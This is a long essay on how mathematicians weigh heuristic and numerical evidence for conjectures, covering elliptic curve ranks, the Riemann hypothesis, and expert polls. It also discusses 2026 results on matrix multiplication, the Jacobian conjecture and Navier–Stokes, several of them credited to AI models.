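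On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof that the average size of the 5-torsion in imaginary quadratic fields is exactly 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits the work to Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 and guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The main theorem of the 191-page paper has a Lean proof. The best previous upper bound, from 2000, was about X^(5/4) for the total size of the 5-torsion in fields up to size X, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). That bound was too weak to show that the average was finite.

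The theorem implies that 5 divides the class number in at most 25% of fields in the long run, which is close to the 24% prediction but does not prove it. The bound holds because the 5-torsion has at least 5 elements whenever 5 divides the class number, 4 more than the minimum of 1, while the average is only 1 more than the minimum. The theorem alone gives no lower bound, because a few fields with huge 5-torsion could produce the same average.

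A companion paper closes the corresponding gap for 3 by proving that the square of the size of the 3-torsion has a bounded average, so a few extreme fields cannot account for the whole average size. Therefore 3 divides the class number in a positive proportion of quadratic fields, though the theorem does not show that the proportion is 44%.

### When the data disagreed: ranks of elliptic curves

The rank of an elliptic curve is the number of independent points with fractional coordinates needed to generate infinitely many others. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many such points. Under the minimalist conjecture, half of all elliptic curves have rank 0 and half have rank 1, so the average rank is ½. Mathematicians have good reason to expect odd and even ranks to be equally common, and a rank of 2 or more seems to require a coincidence.

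For decades the data seemed to conflict with the conjecture. *Average ranks of elliptic curves* (Bektemirov, Mazur and colleagues, 2007) reviewed a database of 136,832,795 curves, sorted by conductor, a measure of complexity. The average rank was about 0.87 and still rising at the largest conductors. About two thirds of the curves had infinitely many fractional points, while the conjecture predicts half.

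Bektemirov and colleagues argued that the data and the conjecture could both be right. A heuristic based on random matrices, which also describe the statistics of zeta zeros, predicts that the number of curves with even rank of at least 2 grows like X^(19/24) · (log X)^(3/8), where X limits the size of the curve's discriminant. The number of all curves grows like X^(20/24), so the predicted share of these higher-rank curves tends to 0, but slowly, because the exponents differ by only 1/24. It falls by just 12% between X = 10⁴ and X = 10⁸. Over such a range, nobody could tell from the data whether the share was falling to 0 or levelling off.

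In larger datasets, the average rank has moved towards the conjectured value. Balakrishnan, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Databases of Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height and Distributions of Selmer Groups*, listed all 238,764,310 elliptic curves up to a given height, a measure of the size of a curve's coefficients. The average rank rose until the height reached about 6 × 10⁸ and then began to fall. They also took random samples of 100,000 curves at larger heights, where the average fell at every step, from 0.888 just above 10¹¹ to 0.813 just above 10¹⁶.

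Voight (2026), in *Experiments and expectations in computational algebra*, sampled 10,000 curves at each power of ten from 10¹⁰ to 10⁴⁵. The standard method cannot decide between rank 0 and rank 2 for about 10% of large curves. If the undecided curves have the lowest rank the computation allows, the results approach an even split between ranks 0 and 1 at the upper end of the range.

Voight and colleagues are developing a statistical test for these cases. For one such curve, it favours rank 0 by a Bayes factor of about 20 million. But the test assumes that certain sums over primes vary as a random model predicts, so it partly depends on the kind of reasoning it supports.

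Theorems give firmer support. Manjul Bhargava and Arul Shankar proved that the average rank is below 0.885 when curves are ordered by height, and that at least 83.75% of curves have rank 0 or 1. Smith proved that curves of rank 2 or more make up 0% of each family of "quadratic twists", the curves dy² = f(x) where f is fixed and d varies over whole numbers. For these families, the heuristic was right and the trend many people saw in the data was temporary. Watkins (2004) found a similar pattern for the curves x³ + y³ = m. Data from the 1980s had suggested that a positive share of these curves had rank 2 or more, but that share did not appear to persist in a larger computation.

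*Heuristics for the arithmetic of elliptic curves* (2017) explains a bolder heuristic, which models rank with random integer matrices and predicts that only finitely many curves have rank above 21. A separate argument by Granville also leads to 21. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, and in October Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li found one of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported. The heuristic allows finitely many exceptions, so these records do not refute it, but an infinite family of curves with rank 22 or more would.

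### Formalizing the presumption of independence

All these arguments assume that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) whether this assumption can be turned into a precise method. They credit the idea to earlier work, including Terence Tao's 2012 argument for the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three numbers a, b and c where a + b = c.

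"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" proposes a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it and returns an estimate of its value. It treats the parts of the expression as independent unless given an argument to the contrary. A new argument can raise or lower the estimate, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever one learns later. For the number of ways to write 1,000 as a sum of two primes, Cramér's model alone gives 15, and adding the argument about divisibility raises the estimate to 27. Logical induction, by contrast, derives its probabilities from a betting market and does not take heuristic arguments as input.

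An estimator should be linear, meaning that the estimate for a sum equals the sum of the estimates. It should also respect proofs, so if an argument proves that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate must not be negative. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that its estimates of some kind are usually too low, those estimates should already be higher.

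Christiano and colleagues left open whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Follow-up work in 2024 refined the requirements but did not settle the question.

One difficulty is that arguments can be chosen selectively. Suppose a sum has a million terms whose signs follow no pattern, and someone computes and reports only positive terms. Every reported value is correct, but an estimator that assumes the remaining terms average 0 will greatly overestimate the sum. The estimator would need to account for how the arguments were chosen.

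It is also unclear which quantities to presume independent. A number near x is prime if no prime up to √x divides it. If we treat these divisibility conditions as independent and multiply the factors 1 − 1/p, we get a prime density of about 1.12/log x, which is 12% too high. Cramér's model avoids this error only because the correct density is built into it.

Finally, the approach relies on the no-coincidence principle, which holds that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. The absence of positive integer solutions to x³ + y³ = z³ looks like a coincidence when cubes are treated as random numbers, but the structure of the curve explains it. Nobody has shown that such an explanation always exists. If some true statements have none, an estimator could remain badly wrong about them no matter how many arguments it was given.

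## Analogy and combined evidence: the Riemann hypothesis before its proof

In 1735 Leonhard Euler used an analogy to find the exact value of 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …, about ten years before he could prove it. The case for the Riemann hypothesis also relied on an analogy, along with computed zeros, random models and partial theorems. Combining several kinds of evidence can justify far more confidence than any one of them alone, but only if each could have failed independently of the others.

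### Euler's infinite polynomial

Adding up Euler's series directly takes about a million terms to get six decimal places. As Varadarajan (2007) recounts in *Euler and his work on infinite series*, Euler turned it into one that converges much faster and computed the sum as 1.644934.

To find the exact value, he started from a fact about polynomials. A polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is a product of factors 1 − x/r, one for each root r. The function sin x / x equals 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …, which looks like a polynomial that never ends, and its roots are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. If the rule for polynomials still applies, then

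sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives an x² term with coefficient −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². The coefficient on the left is −1/6, so 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … must equal π²/6.

Euler had good reasons to trust this. The value π²/6 matched all the digits he had computed, and he had not searched through many formulas to find one that fitted. The same method gives π⁴/90 for the sum of 1/n⁴, and similar formulas for higher even powers. Euler also computed such sums numerically, up to the twelfth power, according to Varadarajan's *Euler at 300* (2007). A wrong method might come close to one sum by accident, but close agreement with several would be hard to explain. The method also recovered known results. Setting x = π/2 in the product gives John Wallis's formula for π from the 1650s, and applying the method to 1 − sin x gives Leibniz's series π/4 = 1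 − 1/3 + 1/5 − ….

But the method fails for other functions, because a function's roots do not determine it. The function e^(x²) is never 0, so multiplying sin x / x by it leaves the roots unchanged. The coefficient of x² becomes 5/6, and Euler's method then gives −5π²/6 for a sum of positive terms. Varadarajan lists an objection of this kind, along with the possibility that the sine has complex roots that Euler had missed. Euler knew of many of these objections. He later proved the product formula for the sine by writing the sine as a limit of ordinary polynomials that he could factor explicitly. The evidence had supported this formula, but not the general rule from which he had guessed it.

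### Twelve trillion zeros

In the Simons Foundation's *Shadows of Evidence*, the mathematician Barry Mazur distinguishes three modes of plausible reasoning: from consequences, from randomness and from analogy. Mathematicians used all three to support the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part ½.

The most direct test is to compute zeros and check that each lies on the line. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) calls these computations "overwhelming evidence" and traces them from 15 zeros in 1903 to 1,104 in 1950, when Alan Turing used an early computer in Manchester, and 1.5 billion in 1986. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10¹²*, checked the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 zeros. A 2004 computation had covered almost as many, but it was unclear how it had controlled rounding errors. Platt and Trudgian used interval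 arithmetic, which carries guaranteed upper and lower bounds through every step.

Such a check compares two counts of the zeros up to a given height, meaning imaginary part. The first count covers zeros on the line. There, one can rescale the zeta function to a real-valued function Z(t) with the same zeros, where t is the height, and each sign change of Z(t) marks a zero. The second count comes from a separate formula for the total number of zeros, on or off the line. If the two counts agree, no zero up to that height lies off the line.

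The doubt about this evidence is that the zeros checked so far may lie too low to be representative. The number of zeros up to height t differs from a smooth estimate by S(t), and Atle Selberg proved that S(t) is typically about √(½ log log t)/π in size. At the top of Platt and Trudgian's range, this is only 0.4. Farmer (2022), in *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis*, cites a warning from Andrew Odlyzko that the zeta function's true behavior is unlikely to appear until S(t) is routinely above 100. By Selberg's formula, that requires heights of around 10^(10^85,700). The largest value of S(t) computed by 2022 was 3.345.

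Ivić, in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, called the numerical evidence perhaps the most important concrete reason for believing the hypothesis, but urged caution about relying on it. He recalled that li(x) exceeds π(x) in every computed case, but not for all x. He also reported that, according to folklore, J. E. Littlewood and Paul Turán thought the hypothesis was false.

Slow growth shows that the computed zeros are unrepresentative in some respects, but not that exceptions become likely higher up. The formula with waves showed how Mertens's conjecture would fail. Farmer points out that nobody had a plausible account of how the Riemann hypothesis would fail, so there was no good way to estimate the chance that a false hypothesis would pass the check.

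### Spacings, random matrices and close pairs

In 1973 Hugh Montgomery studied the distances between zeros, measured in units of the average spacing. He conjectured that the density of pairs at distance u is 1 − (sin πu / πu)², and proved part of this assuming the Riemann hypothesis. At a tenth of the average spacing, the formula gives 0.03, so pairs this close are 3% as common as among randomly scattered points. The same formula describes the eigenvalues of large random unitary matrices. A unitary matrix represents a transformation that preserves lengths, and its eigenvalues are complex numbers that lie on a circle of radius 1. In the 1980s Odlyzko computed large samples of zeros, including 70 million near the 10²⁰th, and their spacings closely matched those of the eigenvalues.

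This agreement was encouraging because the eigenvalues of a unitary matrix always lie on the unit circle. If the zeros were eigenvalues of a suitable infinite analogue of a matrix, the Riemann hypothesis would follow. But the measured spacings of zeros on the line are weak evidence against rare zeros elsewhere, because the statistics would look the same if one zero in a trillion were off the line.

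Some of the computed zeros seemed alarming. In 1956 D. H. Lehmer found that zeros number 6,709 and 6,710 are less than 0.054 of the average spacing apart. Between them Z(t) barely crosses the axis, and subtracting 0.004 from Z(t) would remove both zeros from the line. Mathematicians call such near-failures Lehmer pairs. Ivić explains that if Z(t) turned back before reaching the axis even once, anywhere above a known small height, the hypothesis would be false. He quotes Harold Edwards's remark that the phenomenon "must give pause to even the most convinced believer".

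Farmer replies that the eigenvalues of random unitary matrices also come arbitrarily close together while staying on the unit circle. For small u, Montgomery's formula implies that a fraction of about π²u³/9 of all gaps between zeros are shorter than u. For u = 0.054 this is about one gap in 5,800, so a pair as close as Lehmer's should appear within the first several thousand zeros, which is where he found it.

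Farmer then proposes a rule that no fact with a direct counterpart for unitary matrices, and no computation of the zeta function so far, can count against the hypothesis. This goes slightly too far, because there would have been reason for doubt if Lehmer pairs had been much more common than the matrices predict.

Farmer does accept that the hypothesis could at best be "barely true". Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao had proved that running a certain smooth deformation of the zeta function backwards, by however small an amount, produces zeros off the line. So an argument that would also work for every slightly altered version of the function could not prove the hypothesis. Farmer took this as a sign that a proof would have to use facts about numbers, not as evidence for or against the hypothesis.

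### Finite fields and random signs

The analogy concerns equations over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements, such as the remainders 0 to p − 1 on division by a prime p. The numbers of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 in one of these fields and its extensions define a zeta function, which also has an Euler product. For this equation, the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is that the number of solutions modulo p, plus one for a point at infinity, differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p. When p is 10,007, for example, the total must be within 200 of 10,008.

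André Weil proved the analogue for all curves in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne extended it in the 1970s to equations with any number of unknowns. The analogue closely resembles the original in one important way, since both limit an error to roughly the square root of the quantity being counted. But over a finite field, the zeros come from the eigenvalues of a particular map, which raises each coordinate to the power p. Mathematicians had long sought a counterpart to this map for the ordinary zeta function. Anyone who expected them to find one had reason to give the analogy great weight.

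The argument from randomness goes back to Arnaud Denjoy in 1931. It uses M(x), the sum of the Möbius function over the whole numbers up to x, which appears in Mertens's conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every positive ε, |M(x)| is eventually smaller than x^(½ + ε). About 61% of whole numbers have no repeated prime factor, and each of these adds 1 or −1 to the sum, while the rest add 0. If each sign were decided by an independent toss of a fair coin, M(x) would typically be about 0.78√x in size and would satisfy this bound with probability 1.

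Franklin considers this argument much stronger support than the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to x. That theorem follows from the Riemann hypothesis but is much weaker. The random-sign argument has a serious weakness because the signs are not independent. For example, the sign for 6 is the product of the signs for 2 and 3. The computed values of M(x) stay much closer to 0 than sums of coin tosses would, so the model could be right only about the power of x and not about the detailed behavior. The model also assumes that no hidden rule favors one sign, and a hidden rule of this kind did exist in the circle packings.

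### Theorems about most of the zeros

Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share of the zeros lie on the line, and later mathematicians raised the proven share to 41.6%. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner, who contributed little beyond encouragement, then asked it to try again. Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that worked on separate tasks. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's arguments.

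Montgomery's methods assumed the Riemann hypothesis, so at first they could not help to prove that zeros lie on the line. Aryan, followed by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, had removed that assumption, and Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The proof studies a quadratic form, a rule that assigns a number to each function in a certain space. Zeros on the line produce directions in which this number is positive, and zeros off the line produce directions in which it is negative. Claude used an average and an average of squares, both of which can be calculated, to find a lower bound for the number of independent directions. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper. Claude also worked with another Anthropic employee to produce a formal proof in Lean.

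The theorem was weaker evidence for the full hypothesis than the jump in the percentage suggests, because it allowed almost a third of the zeros to lie off the line. Even a proof that 100% of zeros lie on the line would have allowed infinitely many exceptions, as long as they became rare enough. A function introduced by Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn shows why this matters.

### A similar function with zeros off the line

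The Davenport–Heilbronn function is a combination of two Dirichlet L-functions. Like the zeta function, it has a symmetry about the line of real part ½ and infinitely many zeros on that line. But it also has infinitely many zeros off the line, including one near 0.8085 + 85.699i. Ivić saw this as a reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis, because a function can share many properties of zeta and still violate the corresponding hypothesis.

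Farmer first replies that at most heights one of the two L-functions in such a combination is much larger than the other, so their sum has nearly the same zeros as the larger one. Occasionally they are about the same size, and then some zeros of the sum lie off the line. Bombieri and Dennis Hejhal proved, under mild extra conditions, that if two L-functions with the same symmetry have all their zeros on the line, then the proportion of their sum's zeros on the line approaches 100% as the height increases, even though some zeros lie off it.

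The important difference is that the Davenport–Heilbronn function has no Euler product. The two L-functions each have one, but adding them does not preserve it. An Euler product rules out zeros with real part above 1, and the Davenport–Heilbronn function has infinitely many of those. Ivić had anticipated this answer and objected that the product's influence might not extend to the line of real part ½. Farmer concedes that nobody could say exactly why the Euler product is so important, and adds that dropping any of the other standard conditions on L-functions also allows counterexamples.

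The hypothesis is known to fail for this example, which makes it a useful control. The example shares the zeta function's symmetry and also has a large share of its zeros on the line, so these properties were weak evidence for the hypothesis. Zeta functions over finite fields have Euler products, which the example lacks, so Weil's and Deligne's theorems were more relevant. The control also supports the numerical evidence, because only about 40 of its zeros lie below the first exception. But this is one example, and it fails for a reason that does not apply to the zeta function. Nobody had an example of an L-function with an Euler product whose first exception came late.

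Ivić's other arguments were weaker. One concerned the integral of |ζ(½ + it)|^(2k) up to height T. Mathematicians expect the error in the formula for this integral to grow like T^(1/4) for k = 1 and T^(1/2) for k = 2. Ivić suggested T^(k/4) in general, which would contradict the Riemann hypothesis for k larger than 4. Farmer answers that the exponent ¾ − 1/2^k fits the same two values without contradicting the hypothesis. A pattern extended from two conjectural cases was weak evidence. Ivić also gave a disproof that depended on an unproved assumption. Since the hypothesis is true, either that assumption is false or the argument has an error.

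### How much of the evidence was independent

If two pieces of evidence are independent both when a statement is true and when it is false, their Bayes factors multiply. Five such pieces with a factor of 10 each give a combined factor of 100,000. If the five come from tests that would all pass or fail together, the combined factor is only 10.

Suppose the Riemann hypothesis had been false because of a pair of zeros just above Platt and Trudgian's limit, one with real part 0.6 and its mirror image with real part 0.4. Every zero they checked would still have been on the line. Counting primes would not have exposed the exception either. In the formula for li(x) − π(x), a zero with real part 0.6 at height γ adds a wave of height about 2x^(0.1)/γ, while a zero on the line adds one of height 2/γ. With γ at 3 × 10¹², the wave from the exceptional zero does not reach height 1 until x is about 6 ×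 10¹²¹, far larger than any x for which π(x) has been computed.

| Evidence | With one exception above the checked range | Overlap with other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion zeros on the line | Unchanged | Includes many of the zeros used for spacings |
| Spacings like those of random matrices | Unchanged in the samples | Montgomery's original theorem assumed the hypothesis |
| Computed values of M(x) | Practically unchanged | The same zeros determine M(x) |
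| 67.2% of zeros on the line | Still a theorem | Uses methods that grew out of Montgomery's |
| Finite-field analogue | Still a theorem | Largely separate from the computations |

The computations were very strong evidence against common exceptions. If one zero in a billion had been off the line throughout the range, Platt and Trudgian should have found about 12,000 exceptions. The computations were almost no evidence against a few exceptions at great heights, and repeating them in the form of spacings or values of M(x) added little. Confidence that no such exceptions existed had to come from the finite-field theorems and from the belief that an exception would need a cause. According to Farmer, people who regard the function as basic may think that a zero could leave the line by accident and that it would take a conspiracy to keep them all there, while people who regard the zeros as basic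 expect any exception to have a purpose.

If Euler's product formula had been wrong, the digits, the sums of higher powers and Wallis's formula would probably all have shown the error. These checks were not fully independent, because they tested the same assumption, but any one of them could have refuted it at once. The Riemann hypothesis had much more evidence, but most of it could not have detected a late failure.

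Farmer wrote only to answer the doubts and did not claim to show that the hypothesis was true. He suggested that someone write a companion paper arguing that there were no good reasons to believe it. The proof of November 2026 settled the question, but we can learn little from it about how well people had judged the evidence. Someone who had given the hypothesis a probability of 0.99 assigned only 1.1 times as much probability to the outcome as someone who had said 0.9. The outcome does count against a confident disbeliever who had said 0.1, since the person who had said 0.99 gave it nearly 10 times as much probability.

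The outcome also cannot show which kind of evidence deserved the most trust, because the computations, the analogy and the random model all favored the same answer. Mertens's conjecture is more informative because the evidence conflicted. The computations supported the conjecture, but a running total of coin tosses would exceed √x infinitely often. The random model correctly predicted that the conjecture was false, even though it poorly described all the computed values of M(x).

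## What experts expected and how famous conjectures came out

Before 2026, most specialists correctly believed the Riemann hypothesis but wrongly expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2. Anyone who cannot assess the mathematics has to treat such beliefs as evidence, and how much weight they deserve depends on how often similar beliefs have been right.

### Three polls on P versus NP

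Hardly anyone records what mathematicians believe about open problems, and the main exception is P versus NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check that fast. A completed sudoku is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method for solving very large ones, although such a method exists if P = NP.

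William Gasarch's *The P=?NP Poll* (2002) reported the views of 100 people. His *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* added polls published in 2012 and 2019.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Neither | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 9% | 30% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 8% | 9% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 88% |

The rise from 61% to 88% seems to come mainly from the disappearance of the undecided group, since the share hardly changed among people who chose a side (last column). The first two polls let people answer in their own words, but the 2019 poll used an online form, and Gasarch suspects that respondents felt obliged to tick one of the boxes. *Guess Which Way?* (2024), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, instead interprets the rise as growing confidence.

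In Gasarch's 2019 poll, 99% of the people he counted as experts chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the others. Their evidence was weaker than that level of agreement suggests. Richard Karp, who helped found the field, wrote in the first poll that the only argument available was that every attempt to find a fast algorithm for the hardest problems in NP had failed. That failure supports P ≠ NP only to the extent that people would have found such an algorithm if it existed.

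Gasarch also asked believers in P ≠ NP to imagine three respected theorists telling them that someone had settled the problem, without saying which way. Of 89 people, 72 stuck with P ≠ NP. The other 17 switched, and Gasarch would have too. Many theorists think that one clever algorithm could prove P = NP at any time, while a proof of P ≠ NP is far off. On that view, news that the problem is settled is evidence for P = NP. Someone who gives P ≠ NP a probability of 0.97, but thinks a solution this year would be ten times as likely if P = NP, should lower that probability to about 0.76 on hearing the news.

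The polls cannot yet be scored on their main question because the problem was still open in late November 2026, but some of the predicted dates have passed. In 2002, 17 of the 79 people who answered the question about timing expected a solution before 2020.

### Aaronson's probability

A poll of which way experts lean would give the same result whether everyone in the majority were 55% sure or 99% sure. Scott Aaronson is one of the few experts to give numbers, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Aaronson had put P ≠ NP at 97%, lowered this to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it to 96% when both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The rise from 95% to 96% corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1.3.

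We can check whether the first step was the right size. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that certain problems in NP take a time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. It implies P ≠ NP, so refuting it removes some of the ways in which P ≠ NP could have been true. If someone gave the hypothesis a probability e and P ≠ NP a probability of 0.97, the new probability of P ≠ NP is

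(0.97 − e)/(1 − e)

This equals 0.95 if e was 0.4, but only 0.85 if e was 0.8. So a drop of two points makes sense for someone who already had serious doubts about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or who saw something in the refutation that favoured P ≠ NP. Anyone who had been confident of both statements should have lowered their estimate by much more.

### Pak's question

In his 2020 blog essay *What if they are all wrong?*, Igor Pak asked what would follow if many of the conjectures that guide research are false, and urged mathematicians to take disproof seriously. He later helped disprove the bunkbed conjecture. In IFLScience's *Maths Bunkbed Conjecture Has Been Proven False After 40 Years*, Pak says it lasted so long because people saw no reason to look for a counterexample to something that seemed obviously true. A conjecture that nobody tries to refute will survive whether or not it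 is true, so its age alone is almost no evidence for it. *Our Thoughts on PNP* (2020), on Lipton's blog, raises the same worry about P ≠ NP and notes that many conjectures were resolved only when someone worked in the right direction.

The problems settled in 2026 put such beliefs to the test.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

Each entry in the product of two n-by-n matrices is a sum of n products, so the schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method extends to larger matrices by cutting each one into four blocks, treating the blocks as the entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, and multiplying the blocks in the same way. Doubling n therefore multiplies the number of multiplications by 7 instead of 8, so it grows like n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest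 power of n that any method can reach, up to arbitrarily small margins.

The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, so the matrix multiplication exponent ω is at least 2. Most experts expected it to be exactly 2, according to IFLScience's *Chasing Perfection in a Long Standing Theoretical Computing Riddle*, which was published before the answer was known. Computers can multiply two long whole numbers or two polynomials in little more time than it takes to read them, which provided a precedent. But Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions about whether ω equals 2 ultimately depended on a sense of how the world should be.

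Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd also gave a conditional argument in 1990, showing that ω would be 2 if a certain combinatorial construction existed. Noga Alon, Amir Shpilka and Christopher Umans later proved that it cannot exist if the sunflower conjecture, a statement about families of sets, is true. Anyone who believed the sunflower conjecture therefore had to give up this reason for expecting ω to be 2, though other possible ways to prove it remained open.

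The best upper bound fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.376 in 1990, but by 2024 it had only reached about 2.371. The long stall could mean that the true value was not far below, or that the method had reached its limit. Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall supported the second explanation in 2015 by proving that a broad version of the method could never give a bound below about 2.308.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's model got past that barrier with a different argument. The bound fell below 2.258 in late September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in early October (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Several researchers then proved the 9/4 bound again, and Shpilka (2026) explained the result to other theorists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and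 Jeroen Zuiddam showed that this kind of argument also has a limit and cannot give a bound below 9/4.

That looked like the situation in 2015, when a theorem had also shown the limit of the best method. This time the method's limit turned out to hold for every algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can beat 9/4, with the value of the exponent checked in Lean. The proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists and uses it to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the networks become smaller than a separate theorem allows, which is a contradiction.

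Maier suggests that the true value explains why earlier methods stalled near 2.37. The 2015 barrier explains this better, because they stalled 0.12 above the true value and progress resumed as soon as someone used a different method.

### Why weak lower bounds were not evidence for 2

For decades the best lower bounds were constant multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n². A constant factor does not affect the exponent, so nothing proved before 2026 ruled out ω = 2. One could argue that this supports ω = 2, because someone would have found a larger lower bound if one existed.

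But theorists had no technique that could have proved ω > 2. Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson proved in 2017 that one large family of methods could never give a lower bound greater than a constant times n². Suppose that, if ω > 2, theorists had a 2% chance of proving it by 2025. The absence of a proof then had probability 0.98 if ω > 2 and 1 if ω = 2, so it favours ω = 2 by a Bayes factor of only 1.02.

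Computed cases did not help either. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) notes that even the best method for 3-by-3 matrices is unknown. Bläser proved that multiplying 3-by-3 matrices takes at least 19 multiplications, so no 3-by-3 scheme, applied to blocks as Strassen's is, can give an exponent below 2.68. For larger matrices, n^(9/4) exceeds n² by a factor of n^(1/4), which is only 10 for matrices with 10,000 rows. The new theorem gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n-by-n matrices, which exceeds Bläser's 2.5n² only when n is above 625.

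Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω = 2. Aaronson had doubted it, but only because there was no strong argument for it. The proof that ω > 2 surprised Aaronson more than the answer itself, because proving any lower bound above 2 had seemed about as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

Another OpenAI paper released that day concerned the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves. The standard method, from the 1960s, takes about N log N steps for N data points. The paper proves that the right order is about N times the square root of log N in a model that counts linear operations. In both problems, the answer was strictly between the obvious minimum and the best method found before.

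### Unit distances

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be at distance 1. A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen carefully. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1. With larger numbers in place of 65, the number of pairs grows faster than any fixed multiple of n, but more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1.

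Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs at distance 1 among n points in the plane cannot grow as fast as n raised to any fixed power above 1. Specialists generally expected this to be right, mainly because nobody had substantially improved on a grid arrangement. The best proved upper bound, from 1984, was a constant times n^(4/3), far above the conjectured growth. Results for other ways of measuring distance were mixed. Jiří Matoušek proved that for most of them the count stays close to n, but Pavel Valtr found one for which it reaches n^(4/3).

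*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) recounts how an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample in 2026. It showed that, for infinitely many n, some arrangements exceed n raised to a fixed power above 1. As with the bunkbed conjecture, the long failure to find a counterexample mainly reflected the limits of the searches.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939 how to recognize such maps. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, this determinant is a nonzero constant. The Jacobian conjecture is that the converse also holds, for complex numbers and any number of variables.

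The evidence for the Jacobian conjecture was mixed. Stuart Wang proved it for polynomials of degree at most 2, and T. T. Moh verified it for two variables up to degree 100. But in 1994 Sergey Pinchuk found that a related statement for real numbers, which requires only that the determinant is never 0, is false. Specialists disagreed, and in 1997 Arno van den Essen published a paper called *To believe or not to believe*.

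In July 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged turns it into a counterexample in every higher dimension. It does not settle the two-variable case. Moh's computation still stands because it covered only two variables.

To check a counterexample of this kind, a reader only has to compute one determinant and confirm that two different points have the same image. Such a pair must exist, because a polynomial map from complex space to itself that sends different points to different images always has a polynomial inverse.

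### Navier–Stokes and invariant subspaces

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. The open problem was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered its million-dollar prize for either answer, and experts had reasons to take both seriously. Flows in two dimensions always stay smooth, but Terence Tao showed in 2014 that an altered version of the three-dimensional equations with the same energy balance can blow up, so the energy balance alone could not guarantee smoothness.

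OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, with a Lean proof, on 8 September 2026. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster had described related progress, made with Alpöge, a few hours earlier. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun, and Buckmaster was holding back a proof of blowup for a version of the equations with weaker friction until Lean had checked it. Experts had no clear majority view beforehand, so the solution cannot count for or against expert opinion.

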